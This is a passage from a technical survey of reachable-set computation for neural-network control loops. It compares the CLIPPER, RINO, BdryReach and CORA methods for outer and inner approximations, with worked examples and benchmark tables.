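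Fewer samples can be enough if the initial set has a smooth boundary. *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set* (2023) gives tighter bounds for this case when F is a submersion, meaning its derivative has full rank everywhere. A fold violates this condition too. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets*, treat continuous-time systems with disturbances. Sampling disturbances directly is impractical there because a disturbance can take a new value at every instant. They show that one trajectory for each direction on a sphere is enough to recover the hull exactly. Along each trajectory, a second differential equation tracks a direction, and the disturbance always takes its most extreme value in a direction computed from the tracked one. With finitely many directions spaced δ apart, the error bound is proportional to δ².

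The number of directions still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The basic theorem also requires that disturbances can push the state in every direction and that the dynamics are smooth, which excludes ReLU controllers.

### Combining search with outer bounds

Simulations can also guide a rigorous computation, such as the interval method for computing outer sets in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020). On a robotic arm example, the guided method gave the same result as their earlier method with about 3% of the computation. One can also use samples to choose a candidate set, then certify it with a separate proof.

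CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues presented in September 2026, uses branch and bound. It starts with the whole initial set as one piece and bounds the unrolled closed loop over it, using linear relaxations of both the plant and the network. If the bounds prove the requirement, the piece needs no more work. If the algorithm finds an initial state in the piece whose trajectory violates the requirement, it returns that state and stops. Otherwise it splits the piece in two and repeats the process on each part.

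The split can divide the initial set along one coordinate, divide the set of states at a later step, or separate the cases in which a neuron's input is above or below a threshold. CLIPPER uses gradients to estimate which split would improve the bound most, then cuts near the middle of the interval. With a limit of 96 pieces on two benchmarks, splitting both the initial set and later sets of states gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting the initial set alone. CLIPPER did not split a neuron on any of the 12 competition problems, because most of the error came from relaxing the plant.

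CLIPPER proved six of the eight requirements that hold, more than any of the five other tools. On the cruise controller it took 0.5 seconds, against 10 for immrax and 60.4 for CORA. CORA was faster on the three problems that involve steering a vehicle, once by a factor of 14, and its final sets were more often the tightest. For the four requirements that fail, the tools only had to compute reachable sets. Akinwande and colleagues report no counterexample that CLIPPER found, so these experiments don't test its ability to falsify requirements.

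### Does a safety question need an inner set?

One can argue that sampling makes inner approximations unnecessary for checking whether a system can reach a set U. If an inner approximation meets U, then some trajectory enters U, and that trajectory is enough to show that U is reachable. If a trajectory enters the interior of U, then by continuity so do those from all sufficiently close initial states, and random sampling will eventually find one. If the reachable set stays a positive distance from U, an outer approximation will eventually prove it when the initial set is split finely enough, provided that the relaxation error vanishes as the pieces shrink. Sampling and refinement can both continue forever without an answer only when the reachable set touches U without entering its interior. An inner approximation that leaves any gap to the boundary of the reachable set would miss that contact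 too.

This argument is correct, but random sampling may take a long time to find a violation. The airplane has six uncertain starting values. If the violating starts filled a tenth of the range of each, random sampling would hit them once in a million draws on average. An adversarial search can find a violation much faster, but it can also get stuck at a local optimum.

Simulations and outer bounds can leave many cases undecided, as they did for an emergency braking system whose network reads generated images and which must stop the car before it reaches an obstacle. Cai, Fan and Bak divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, ran 5,000 simulations per cell, and then used outer bounds to try to prove the safety of the cells where no simulation had failed. This left 3,868 cells undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of them, but 1,105 of those results follow from a simple bound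 on stopping distance that ignores what the network computes. Of the remaining 2,752 cells, an inner set could help only with those that are unsafe.

Runs can also partly measure how loose an outer set is, which is another use Goubault and Putot give for inner sets. On the tanh loop, the relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.687, and a single run from −0.881 reaches 0.533, so the bound is at most 0.154 too high. The same comparison works in any direction and in any number of dimensions.

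Simulation alone cannot prove that a system can reach every point of a region. In Goubault and Putot's example, showing that a cannon can hit every point of a target means accounting for infinitely many end states. A finite number of runs covers only finitely many of them, so the proof must also control how F behaves between those runs.

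## RINO: inner bounds from the slopes of the closed loop

To prove that a loop reaches every state in a region, one has to know how F behaves between the simulated runs. RINO, a program that Goubault and Putot presented in 2022, uses bounds on the slopes of the whole closed loop to constrain this behaviour. *Forward inner-approximated reachability of non-linear continuous systems* (Goubault and Putot, 2017) had developed the approach for differential equations without a network. Most earlier methods ran the system backwards in time and then needed an optimiser or a topological check. RINO only runs it forwards and builds its inner sets entirely from outer enclosures. It accepts networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, both smooth S-shaped functions.

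### The mean-value inner theorem

Take one coordinate of the end state, such as a car's position after 5 seconds, and write q(x) for its value when the loop starts at x. The initial set is a box with centre c, and rᵢ is half its width in direction i. Suppose a rigorous computation shows that q(c) lies somewhere in [a, b], and that the slope of q in direction i has an absolute value of at least mᵢ everywhere in the box. Then the loop reaches every value in

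[b − Σ mᵢrᵢ, a + Σ mᵢrᵢ].

Goubault and Putot derive this from the mean-value theorem in *Robust under-approximations and application to reachability of non-linear control systems with disturbances*. If mᵢ is positive, the slope in direction i never changes sign, so q is larger at one end of that side of the box than at the other. Moving from the centre to the end with the larger q in every such direction, while leaving the other coordinates at their central values, raises q by at least Σ mᵢrᵢ. Moving to the opposite ends lowers q by at least the same amount. The value of q at the centre lies between a and b, so q is at least a + Σ mᵢrᵢ at the first point and at most b − Σ mᵢrᵢ at the second. Since q is continuous and the box is connected, q takes every value from b − Σ mᵢrᵢ up to a + Σ mᵢrᵢ.

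The RINO paper's example is q = u² − 2w, with u and w both between 2 and 3. The value at the centre is 1.25, the slope in u lies between 4 and 6, and the slope in w is always −2. Multiplying each variable's smallest absolute slope by its half-width and adding the results gives 4·0.5 + 2·0.5 = 3, so the inner interval is 1.25 ± 3, or [−1.75, 4.25]. The exact range is [−2, 5].

The interval is empty when b − a exceeds 2 Σ mᵢrᵢ, which can happen because the slopes are small or the enclosure of the centre value is wide. A direction in which the slope might be zero adds nothing to the sum, as on the tanh loop with its full initial set.

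Using one slope bound for the whole box makes the inner approximation smaller than necessary if the slopes vary a lot, so Goubault and Putot also bound the slopes separately on nested shells around the centre. For x² − x on [2, 3], the slope is at least 3.5 on the middle half of the interval and at least 3 on the rest. This raises the guaranteed movement from 1.5 to 0.25·3.5 + 0.25·3 = 1.625, and the inner interval grows from [2.25, 5.25] to [2.125, 5.375].

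### Enclosing the centre run and the slopes

For a neural loop, q has no formula to differentiate by hand, so RINO has to enclose both the solution of the plant's equation x′ = f(x, u) and the slopes of that solution. It divides time into short steps and writes the solution on each step as a Taylor expansion in time, whose coefficients come from differentiating the equation repeatedly. The last term depends on the state at some unknown moment in the step, so RINO first looks for a rough set R that contains the solution throughout the step. If the step has length h and begins in a set S, R suffices if it contains S + [0, h]·f(R).

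The plant x′ = −x, an exercise in Goubault and Putot, in *Inner- and outer-approximation of general quantified expressions*, is simple enough to do by hand. Let the run start at 1 and last for one second. R = [0, 1] passes the test, because 1 − [0, 1]·[0, 1] = [0, 1]. An expansion to third order gives

x(1) = 1 − 1 + 1/2 − x(s)/6

for some moment s, and since x(s) lies in [0, 1], x(1) lies between 0.333 and 0.5. The slope of x(1) with respect to the start obeys the same equation, also begins at 1, and so has the same bounds.

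When the starts range over [0.9, 1.1], the theorem with a third-order expansion gives an interval from 0.5 − 0.033 to 0.333 + 0.033, which is empty because its lower end is above its upper end. With a fifth-order expansion, the centre value lies between 0.3667 and 0.375, and the inner interval is [0.338, 0.403], compared with the exact range of [0.331, 0.405]. The slope never comes near zero here, and the third-order expansion fails only because its enclosure of the centre run is too wide.

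RINO stores the sets as zonotopes. It writes each coordinate as an affine form, a centre value plus multiples of shared symbols that range over [−1, 1]. It carries the same symbols through the plant and the network, which preserves the dependence between state and command. It encloses the tanh activation function as it would any other formula built from exponentials.

The slopes form a matrix J(t), the Jacobian, whose entries give the change in each coordinate at time t per unit change in each starting value. Within a control period it satisfies

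J′ = (∂f/∂x)·J + (∂f/∂u)·K, with K = π′(x(tₖ))·J(tₖ),

where tₖ is the moment of the last reading and π′ is the matrix of the network's own slopes. K stays constant during the period because the command does. J starts as the identity matrix, and RINO encloses it with the same Taylor method. The network's slopes are easy to evaluate, since the derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh².

RINO then has an enclosure of the centre run and one of the Jacobian over all starts, and it applies the theorem to them at each time an inner set is needed. It never computes an inner set from the previous one. Unlike in a program that works through one control period at a time, an empty result at one time therefore doesn't force the later ones to be empty. The errors in the outer enclosures still accumulate.

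Goubault and Putot tried both methods on a discrete-time model of how honeybees choose a nest site. The model has five variables and no neural network. Building each inner set from the previous one took 1.7 seconds, but the bounds were imprecise after 800 steps and later diverged. Differentiating the whole chain of steps took 57 seconds and gave usable sets for 1,500 steps.

### Reaching a state whatever the disturbance does

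Some uncertain quantities, such as wind, are not available for anyone to choose. A state is *robustly reachable* if, for every disturbance, some permitted start and input lead to it. To find such states, keep mᵢ and rᵢ for the starts and inputs. Let sⱼ be half the range of disturbance j, and let Mⱼ be an upper bound on the absolute slope of q in that direction. The inner interval becomes

[b − Σ mᵢrᵢ + Σ Mⱼsⱼ, a + Σ mᵢrᵢ − Σ Mⱼsⱼ].

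The formula uses the smallest contribution the chosen quantities can make and the largest amount the disturbance can take away. The outer interval swaps a and b and uses the largest slopes for the chosen quantities and the smallest for the disturbances.

If w is a disturbance in the earlier example q = u² − 2w, the inner interval shrinks from [−1.75, 4.25] to [0.25, 2.25], and the outer one is [−0.75, 3.25]. The exact robust range is [0, 3].

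A state is robustly reachable if, for every disturbance, some start leads to it. The start may therefore depend on the disturbance, including the part that has not happened yet. For x⁺ = x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1 and starts in [−1, 1], the state 0.5 is robustly reachable because the start 0.5 − w leads to it, although no single start leads to 0.5 under two different disturbances. Goubault and Putot point out that this order of "for every" and "some" is the reverse of the classical one, in which someone has to choose the control without knowing the disturbance. If a robust inner set meets U, then every disturbance has some start that leads to U, but this doesn't identify a start that leads to U under every disturbance.

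None of RINO's published experiments with neural loops include a disturbance, so they test only the plain formula.

### Inner bounds on the benchmark loops

Goubault and Putot ran RINO on 14 combinations of plant and network. The main example, B1, has the plant

x₁′ = x₂,  x₂′ = u·x₂² − x₁,

and a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, which reads the state every 0.2 seconds. The starts lie in [0.8, 0.9] × [0.5, 0.6] and the run lasts 7 seconds. With a sigmoid network, the outer interval for x₁ at the end is [0.1016, 0.1533], with a width of 0.052. The inner interval is [0.1209, 0.1340], with a width of 0.013. For x₂ there is an outer interval, [0.1719, 0.2004], but no inner one.

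The table lists the main inner bounds, all at the final time. The runs used time steps of 0.05, except for the discrete mountain car, which used steps of 1. TORA is the cart with the rotating actuator.

| Loop and activation | Coordinate | Outer interval | Inner interval | Inner width / outer width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete mountain car, sigmoid | position | [−0.871, −0.683] | [−0.825, −0.730] | 51% |
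| Discrete mountain car, sigmoid | velocity | [−0.0269, −0.0141] | [−0.0237, −0.0173] | 50% |
| Cruise control, tanh | follower's position | [159.88, 161.02] | [160.03, 160.87] | 74% |
| TORA, tanh | cart position | [0.0225, 0.0483] | [0.0291, 0.0418] | 49% |
| TORA, tanh | cart velocity | [−0.808, −0.780] | [−0.804, −0.785] | 70% |
| B1, sigmoid | x₁ | [0.1016, 0.1533] | [0.1209, 0.1340] | 25% |
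| B3, tanh | x₁ | [0.2256, 0.2530] | [0.2351, 0.2435] | 31% |
| B4, tanh | x₂ | [−0.0349, −0.0231] | [−0.0324, −0.0256] | 58% |

The discrete mountain car is the only loop with an inner bound on every coordinate. It models an underpowered car in a valley over 75 steps, with a network of two layers of 200 neurons. The continuous version has no inner bound on any coordinate, although its outer interval for the position is narrower (0.135 wide, against 0.188). Goubault and Putot listed this loss of accuracy for further investigation. B1 with a tanh network, B2 and both versions of B5 also lack inner bounds, so five of the 14 runs have none.

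For cruise control, RINO also reports inner intervals for the lead car that match the outer ones to every printed digit. This match is weak evidence of the method's accuracy on neural loops, because the network does not influence the lead car. The follower's speed and acceleration have no inner bound. The initial ranges were also narrower than those in the 2026 competition, with the lead car's position, for example, varying by 1 instead of 20.

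In all 13 continuous-time runs, RINO gives no inner bound for the coordinate whose equation contains the network's command. One likely reason is that the controller acts directly on this coordinate and cancels much of the effect of the initial state on it, so the enclosure of the slopes includes or nearly includes zero. In cruise control and TORA, the inner bounds are for positions and velocities that the command influences only through other variables.

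Smaller time steps make the bounds worse on B1, although a growing gap between the bounds is supposed to be a signal to use them. With steps of 0.01 instead of 0.05, the outer interval for x₁ widens from 0.052 to 0.094 and the inner interval disappears. For the tanh version, the outer interval for x₂ becomes more than four times as wide. Goubault and Putot describe RINO's precision as relatively stable across time steps, which fits their other benchmarks better than B1. They explain that a smaller step makes the Taylor expansion more accurate but also makes the program simplify its sets more often. B1 needs 140 steps at the coarser setting and 700 at the finer one.

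### Speed against two outer-only tools

Goubault and Putot compared RINO with Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN*, which compute only outer sets. On B1 with a sigmoid network, RINO took 0.77 seconds, Verisig 2.0 took 81 seconds and ReachNN* took 67 seconds. On cruise control, RINO took 7.65 seconds, Verisig 2.0 took more than an hour and ReachNN* timed out. RINO's times include computing its inner sets.

They write that RINO was 13 to 638.5 times as fast as the other two tools. That range matches the times measured with RINO running directly on the laptop and the other two running inside a software container, which slows a program down. With all three in containers, RINO was 8.9 to about 500 times as fast. The abstract's claim that RINO is always at least ten times as fast therefore fails narrowly on B5, where ReachNN* took about nine times as long. With time steps of 0.01, the smallest factor drops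 to 5.7.

When RINO used time steps of 0.05, its outer sets were comparable with those of Verisig 2.0, whose intervals were 0.60 to 2.88 times as wide. ReachNN*'s intervals were 1.04 to 14 times as wide as RINO's in the cases it completed.

Computing the slopes can take most of the running time when the state has many variables, because the Jacobian has an entry for every pair of a state variable and an uncertain quantity, and each entry needs its own enclosure. Goubault and Putot had earlier analysed a quadrotor with 14 state variables and a conventional controller. Computing the outer set took 6.3 seconds, and computing both the outer and inner sets took 996 seconds.

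### Can x₁ exceed 1 in B1?

Goubault and Putot illustrate the use of an inner set by requiring that x₁ in B1 never exceed 1. Some runs come close to this limit soon after the start. If the network's output were zero, x₁² + x₂² would stay constant, so x₁ would peak at 1.08 starting from (0.9, 0.6) and at 0.94 starting from (0.8, 0.5). With the sigmoid network in the loop, RINO's outer set crosses 1, which might be a false alarm. The inner set also crosses 1, so some start violates the requirement.

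The RINO paper says that only the inner set proves that some run passes 1. That is true if the outer set is the only alternative, but rigorously enclosing a single run that passes 1 would also prove it. Some of the paper's sampled runs almost certainly pass 1, because they are hard to tell apart from the outer set in the plot. Enclosing one of those runs would take less computation than bounding the Jacobian over all starts, and it would give a specific start that leads to a violation, which the inner set does not.

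For a single coordinate, two enclosed runs can even replace the inner interval computed from the slopes. The proof of the theorem uses two points of the box, and it uses the slopes only to bound q there. A program could enclose the runs from those two points directly and rely on continuity, as on the tanh loop. The interval between the two end values is at least as wide as the one from the slopes, apart from the numerical error in the two enclosures. In B1, two well-chosen runs would probably certify most of the outer interval for x₁ at 7 seconds, where RINO certifies a quarter of it. They would also give an inner interval for x₂ if their enclosures don't overlap in that coordinate.

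For a single number, two enclosed runs can prove anything the slopes can, even with disturbances. If one start ends below z under every disturbance and another ends above z under every disturbance, then for each disturbance some start on the line between them ends at z. The slopes are still useful for finding good starts, and one computation covers all the coordinates.

Many requirements depend on a single number, which for the cruise controller is the distance minus 1.4 times the follower's speed. Two runs are no longer enough when the region has two or more dimensions.

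### From separate coordinates to a joint set

Inner intervals for each coordinate don't combine into an inner box. For example, the map from x to (x, x) on [−1, 1] covers the full range of each coordinate but never reaches (0.5, −0.5), because the first coordinate is 0.5 only when x = 0.5 and the second is −0.5 only when x = −0.5. The product of the outer intervals, however, always contains the reachable set.

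Goubault and Putot solve this by assigning each starting variable to one coordinate of the end state. The variable can be chosen to bring that coordinate to its target value, but it is a disturbance for every other coordinate. The robust formula then gives an interval for each coordinate, and the product of these intervals is a box inside the reachable set.

This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Suppose the target is (z₁, z₂). For every x₂, some x₁ makes the first coordinate equal z₁, and for every x₁, some x₂ makes the second equal z₂. Replacing both variables with these choices maps the initial box into itself. If the choices vary continuously, as they can for functions built from arithmetic, exponentials and the like, the map has a fixed point, where both coordinates equal their target values.

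In one of their examples, each coordinate has a slope of at least 6.8 in its own variable and at most 0.4 in the other, and both variables have radius 0.1. Separately, each coordinate covers ±0.68. The joint box is ±0.64, because each coordinate's own variable has to offset a change of up to 0.04 from the other variable. Assigning each coordinate the other's variable instead gives no box, since the slopes of 0.4 are only upper bounds and the true slopes may be zero. For the map from x to (x, x), the single variable can be assigned to only one coordinate, so no assignment can give a box with positive area.

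An upright box can be a poor fit even when the reachable set has plenty of area. RINO therefore also tries skewed boxes. It multiplies the end state by the inverse of the Jacobian's central value, which makes each new coordinate depend mostly on one starting variable. It finds an inner box in the new coordinates and then transforms it back. For the map

(2x₁² − x₁x₂ − 1, x₁² + x₂² − 2) on [0.9, 1.1]²,

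no assignment gives an upright box. After the change of coordinates, the inner box is ±0.08 by ±0.085. Transformed back, it is a parallelogram with an area of 0.22, about two thirds of the reachable set's 0.32.

On B1, the skewed boxes fit well for the first few time steps and turn to follow the reachable set. The set later becomes almost a curve, which Goubault and Putot describe as extremely hard to approximate from inside. A joint inner set can be empty even when every coordinate has its own inner interval. It also cannot have more dimensions than there are uncertain starting values. The airplane from the ARCH competition has 12 state variables and six uncertain starting values, so no 12-dimensional box fits inside its reachable set. RINO reports joint sets for two or three coordinates at a time.

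### Covering a target while avoiding an obstacle

Goubault and Putot introduced the sweep-avoid property in 2019. A system has this property for a target set K and a forbidden set L if it can reach every state in K on runs that stay outside L for the whole time span. If it can reach only some states in K this way, it can still reach the target while avoiding L, but it doesn't have the sweep-avoid property.

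The proof combines an outer tube that misses L with an inner set that contains K. It is stricter than it needs to be, because a single run that hits L makes it fail, even if other runs could cover K safely.

In the cannon example, the bullet's launch speed lies between 181 and 185, its launch angle between 2.5 and 3.5, and its mass, which is a disturbance, between 11 and 15. The wall occupies heights up to 2 from time 0.4 to 0.6, and the outer tube stays above it. The target covers heights from 3 to 4 between times 0.75 and 1. It lies inside the robust inner tube, so for every mass, time and height in these ranges, some shot is at that height at that time. Since height is one number, two well-chosen shots could also prove this if their enclosures covered every mass. Proving that the shots reach every point in a region of the plane would need a joint set.

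The published RINO experiments include no sweep-avoid proof for a neural loop. Covering a region in several dimensions would require a joint inner set late in the run, but on B1 RINO no longer produced one at that stage.

### ReLU networks and other tools

RINO doesn't accept ReLU networks, because ReLU has no slope at zero. For a single coordinate, the mean-value argument still works if we allow every slope from 0 to 1 for each neuron whose input could be positive or negative. But this would loosen the bounds on the Jacobian, and the more neurons that could switch, the more slope ranges would include zero. Goubault and Putot considered adding ReLU and expected such a loss of precision. Their lecture slides still describe differentiable activations as "needed for inner-approximations". Enclosing two runs requires only continuity, so it also gives inner intervals for single coordinates of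 ReLU loops.

In 2022, Goubault and Putot knew of no tool other than RINO that computed inner sets for systems controlled by neural networks. The entrants in the 2026 ARCH competition compute only outer sets, for ReLU controllers and all others.

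## Set-boundary methods: following the edge of the initial set

RINO builds joint inner sets by bounding the slopes of the loop over the whole initial set. Set-boundary methods follow only the edge of the initial set and use a topological argument to account for its interior. Researchers developed them for plants described by an ordinary differential equation x′ = f(x) with no network in the loop. Sampled-and-held control by a network can break the property these methods depend on, but there are two ways to repair the argument.

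### The boundary argument

Let F map each initial state to the state reached at time t. If f is Lipschitz continuous, exactly one solution passes through each state, so each end state comes from exactly one initial state. F is then invertible and continuous in both directions, which makes it a *homeomorphism*. Homeomorphisms map interior points to interior points and boundary points to boundary points, so the boundary of the reachable set is the image of the boundary of X₀. Xue, She and Easwaran use this fact to compute inner sets in *Under-Approximating Backward Reachable Sets by Semialgebraic Sets*.

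Let B be any set that contains the image of the edge of X₀. If a connected region C shares no point with B and contains at least one reached state, then the system reaches every state in C.

To prove this, suppose C contained a reached state p and an unreached state y. Some path within C joins p to y, and it must cross the edge of the reachable set. That edge lies in B, but C has no point in B, so y cannot exist.

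B only has to be an outer approximation, so any tool that computes outer approximations can produce it. A loose B makes the inner set smaller but never wrong. In one dimension, the edge of X₀ is two points, and the argument reduces to the two-run shortcut from the tanh example. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces to follow.

The argument also needs one reached state in C. A program can find one by starting at the centre of C and running the system backwards, solving x′ = −f(x) for the same length of time. If an outer enclosure of that backward run lies in X₀, some initial state in X₀ leads to the centre.

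One can also run the system backwards from all of C. If an outer approximation of the resulting initial states lies in X₀, then every y in C came from a state in X₀, so C is an inner approximation and the program doesn't have to follow the edge of X₀. However, the outer approximation is looser when it starts from a whole region than when it starts from a single point.

Running a contracting system in reverse makes errors grow. If lengths in one direction shrink to 0.8 times their size each period, an error of 0.0001 in the end state grows to about 7 after 50 periods in reverse. For the single reached state, one can easily avoid this by enclosing one forward run and checking that the enclosure lies in C.

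### Shrinking an outer set

Xue and colleagues cover the edge with small boxes and then fit inside it a region described by a polynomial inequality. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Their two-variable examples took between 3 and 223 seconds to run, and a three-variable example took 1,227 seconds.

In *Computing Non-Convex Inner-Approximations of Reachable Sets for Nonlinear Continuous Systems*, Kochdumper and Althoff avoid this growth by starting from an outer set and cutting it down. They store the outer set as a polynomial zonotope, which generalizes a zonotope by letting powers and products of the coefficients also multiply the generators. Some coefficients still represent the starting values, so fixing one of these gives the image of a face of the initial set.

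In their example the starts are (α₁, α₂) with both coefficients between −1 and 1. After one second, the first coordinate is

6.39 + 1.06α₁ + 0.50α₂ − 0.02α₁² − 0.01α₁α₂ + 0.05α₃,

where α₃, also between −1 and 1, accounts for the approximation error. Setting α₂ = 1 gives an enclosure of where the top edge of the square goes. The program does this for all four edges and then narrows the ranges of α₁ and α₂ until the remaining set touches none of the four enclosures. It ends with α₁ in [−0.84, 0.84] and α₂ in [−0.84, 0.85], or about 71% of the original square of coefficients. A backward run from the centre completes the proof.

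The amount of computation grows in proportion to n⁵·⁵, where n is the number of state variables. Kochdumper and Althoff compare their method with a 2014 method by Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám, whom they credit with the boundary argument. They measure precision by dividing the width of the inner set by the width of the outer set along each coordinate axis and taking the smallest ratio. On a biological model with seven variables, their ratio was 0.89 and the older method's was 0.25. Their ratio was lower on one of the five benchmarks, a Lotka–Volterra population model (0.32 against 0.4). Their method was faster on four of the five, but the two methods ran on different machines.

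### Zonotope boundaries

Kochdumper and Althoff describe their method for boxes of starts. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis*, extend the approach to zonotopes, which lets their tool, BdryReach, use the inner set from one time step as the initial set for the next. At each step BdryReach

1. finds the faces of the current inner set and cuts them into smaller pieces,
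2. computes outer sets for the whole inner set and for each piece of its edge,
3. shrinks the outer set of the whole until it misses all the edge pieces,
4. runs the centre of the result backwards for one step and checks that it lands in the previous inner set.

Since the backward run covers only one step, errors have little time to grow.

The hexagon from the first section shows how the tool finds faces. Its centre is (1, 2) and its generators are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The tool first takes the horizontal generator, (2, 0). The other two both point upwards, so adding them to the centre gives (2, 4), the midpoint of the top edge, and subtracting them gives (0, 0), the midpoint of the bottom edge. Repeating this with the other generators finds all six edges.

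In n dimensions the program does this for every choice of n − 1 independent generators, and there can be very many choices. For example, a zonotope with 12 dimensions and 24 generators can have almost five million faces. The shrinking step often removes generators, which reduces the number of choices.

The program cuts a face into pieces by removing one generator at a time and splitting off the region that generator sweeps out. If the hexagon were a face of a three-dimensional zonotope, this would cut it into three parallelograms with areas of 8, 8 and 4. The parallelograms don't overlap, and their areas add up to the hexagon's area of 20. Older ways of halving a zonotope often produce overlapping pieces, which makes the program repeat some of its work.

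The shrinking step handles the edge pieces one by one. For each piece, it starts with the generators that point most directly across it. Two linear programs find the range of a generator's coefficient for which the candidate can touch the piece. The step then removes that range and keeps the longer of the two parts that remain. An earlier method shrank the whole set proportionally, even on sides where no edge piece was in the way.

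Ren and colleagues compare BdryReach with the CORA implementation of Kochdumper and Althoff's method. Here, the denominator of the width ratio is the width of the box around 1,000 simulated end states.

| Benchmark | Variables | BdryReach: seconds | Width ratio | CORA: seconds | Width ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical oscillator | 2 | 23.6 | 0.88 | 36.5 | 0.57 |
| Rössler | 3 | 27.7 | 0.76 | 36.6 | 0.78 |
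| Lotka–Volterra | 4 | 10.4 | 0.65 | 335 | 0.34 |
| Six tanks | 6 | 50.8 | 0.82 | 201 | 0.63 |
| Biological model I | 7 | 1.7 | 0.96 | 126 | 0.90 |
| Biological model II | 9 | 72.5 | 0.95 | 188 | 0.88 |
| Twelve tanks | 12 | 236 | 0.77 | 1,835 | 0.56 |

BdryReach was faster than CORA in every case and tighter on all but the Rössler system. Over longer time spans, CORA produced no inner set for any of the seven systems, while BdryReach produced one for each, with ratios between 0.41 and 0.90. But for biological model I, extending the time span from 0.2 to 1.3 units lowered BdryReach's ratio from 0.96 to 0.41 and raised its running time from 1.7 to 463 seconds.

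The ratio makes high-dimensional results look better than a comparison of volumes would. In 12 dimensions, a set with the same shape as the reachable set and 77% of its width in every direction has only about 4% of its volume.

### Subtracting the error directly

Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and Althoff, in *Inner Approximations of Reachable Sets for Nonlinear Systems using the Minkowski Difference*, compute an inner set without using the boundary. At each step they replace the plant's equation with a linear one and compute the reachable set A of the linear version. They also compute a symmetric set E that contains every possible effect of the linearisation error. Adding E to A gives an outer set. The inner set is the *Minkowski difference* of A and E. When E is centred at zero, this consists of the states z for which all of z + E lies in A.

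The proof is the fixed-point argument that gave an inner set from the relaxed tanh loop. There, A was the interval ±0.523 and E was ±0.1635, so their difference is the same ±0.359. The argument requires the error to depend continuously on the initial state, but the map doesn't have to be invertible.

The amount of computation grows in proportion to n⁴·⁵. On five benchmarks, the method took 0.6 to 3.9 seconds, compared with 32 to 238 seconds for Kochdumper and Althoff's method and 2.2 to 16.4 seconds for RINO. Its width ratios ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 and were the best of the three methods on three benchmarks. Both other methods were tighter on the remaining two, although RINO's figures are for separate coordinates only.

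These ratios aren't comparable with those of Ren and colleagues. For the same CORA method on Lotka–Volterra, Ren and colleagues report 0.34, while Wetzlinger and colleagues report 0.82 and list the model with five variables instead of four.

Wetzlinger and colleagues treat only systems without inputs. Their lemma allows folds, so one could apply it to a control loop with a neural network by also subtracting the network's relaxation error. But the difference is empty if the linear set is narrower than the error in any direction, which is likely when the controller flattens the reachable set.

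### Where the argument fails for a sampled network

The boundary argument gives a wrong result for the tanh loop, x⁺ = x − 2 tanh(x) on [−1, 1]. The loop maps the end points −1 and 1 to about 0.523 and −0.523. The interval from 0.524 to 0.6 is connected, contains neither value, and includes 0.532, which the loop reaches. By the boundary argument, the loop would reach the whole interval, including 0.55, but x⁺ never exceeds 0.533.

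The first step fails because the closed loop folds the initial set, so the edge of the reachable set comes from points inside the initial set. Running time backwards is also ambiguous, because the state 0.532 has three possible predecessors, near −0.92, −0.85 and 2.51. Only the first two lie in the initial set.

Runs can merge because the controller is sampled. For any fixed command, the plant's map is invertible, but different initial states receive different commands, and runs under different commands can end at the same state. If the network acted continuously, the loop would be the ordinary differential equation x′ = −2 tanh(x), and runs could not merge. After one second, the initial states 1 and −1 would lead to 0.158 and −0.158, and the loop would reach exactly the states between them. Runs also cannot merge in any Lipschitz plant with continuous feedback from a ReLU network, because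 ReLU networks are Lipschitz continuous. But an inner set computed for continuous feedback is not guaranteed to lie inside the sampled loop's reachable set.

### A short enough control period

Suppose one control period of length T changes the state by x⁺ = x + T·h(x), as it does when the plant simply integrates the network's output h. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of h. If two starts x and y lead to the same state, then

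‖x − y‖ = T·‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ TL·‖x − y‖.

When TL is less than 1, this is possible only if x = y, so the map is invertible. Its inverse is also continuous, so the boundary argument applies again. The argument extends to many periods because a composition of invertible maps is invertible.

In the tanh loop, L is 2, so any period T shorter than 0.5 meets the condition. With T = 0.25, the loop becomes x − 0.5 tanh(x), which maps the end points ±1 to ±0.619, and the argument gives the exact range. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the loop still has no fold on [−1, 1] when T = 1.25 and TL is 2.5.

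Other plants need a slightly longer calculation. Let a and b be Lipschitz constants of the plant's equation in the state and in the command. If two starts lead to the same end state, trace both runs back from it. Their commands differ by at most L·‖x − y‖, so over one period the traced runs can separate by at most

(b/a)(e^(aT) − 1)·L·‖x − y‖.

If the factor in front of ‖x − y‖ is less than 1, the runs cannot get far enough apart to have started at different states. For the cruise controller's plant and its period of 0.1 seconds, this condition holds for networks with a Lipschitz constant up to about 4.4. A program has to use an upper bound on that constant. The easiest bound to compute is the product of the norms of the weight matrices, but it can be far too high for a network with several layers.

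Delays cause much the same problem as sampling, since a command held between samples depends on an old state. In *Safe Over- and Under-Approximation of Reachable Sets for Delay Differential Equations*, Xue, Mosaad and colleagues show how to bound the delay so that the map from initial states to end states is a homeomorphism, then use the boundary argument to compute inner approximations. They suggest that engineers treat the bound as a design limit when choosing sensors and processors. A limit on the control period could serve the same purpose for a loop controlled by a neural network.

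### Excluding the images of singular points

When the period is too long, one can enlarge B instead, because the proof only requires B to contain the edge of the reachable set, wherever that edge comes from.

Suppose F is smooth and has as many outputs as inputs. If x is inside the initial set X₀ and the Jacobian at x is invertible, then by the inverse function theorem F maps a small neighbourhood of x onto a neighbourhood of F(x), so F(x) is inside the reachable set. Every point on the edge of the reachable set therefore comes either from the edge of X₀ or from a *singular point*, where the determinant of the Jacobian is zero. If B encloses the images of the edge of X₀ and of the singular points, the boundary argument is valid even though F folds.

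The singular points of the tanh loop are ±0.881, which lead to ∓0.533. The enlarged B rules out the false region from 0.524 to 0.6 because that region contains 0.533. The region between −0.523 and 0.523 passes, as do the two narrow strips from 0.523 to 0.533 and from −0.533 to −0.523. These three regions and their four endpoints, which individual runs reach, make up the exact range.

In the second period, the loop starts from [−0.533, 0.533], which contains no singular points. The two ends are again enough to give the exact set, [−0.442, 0.442].

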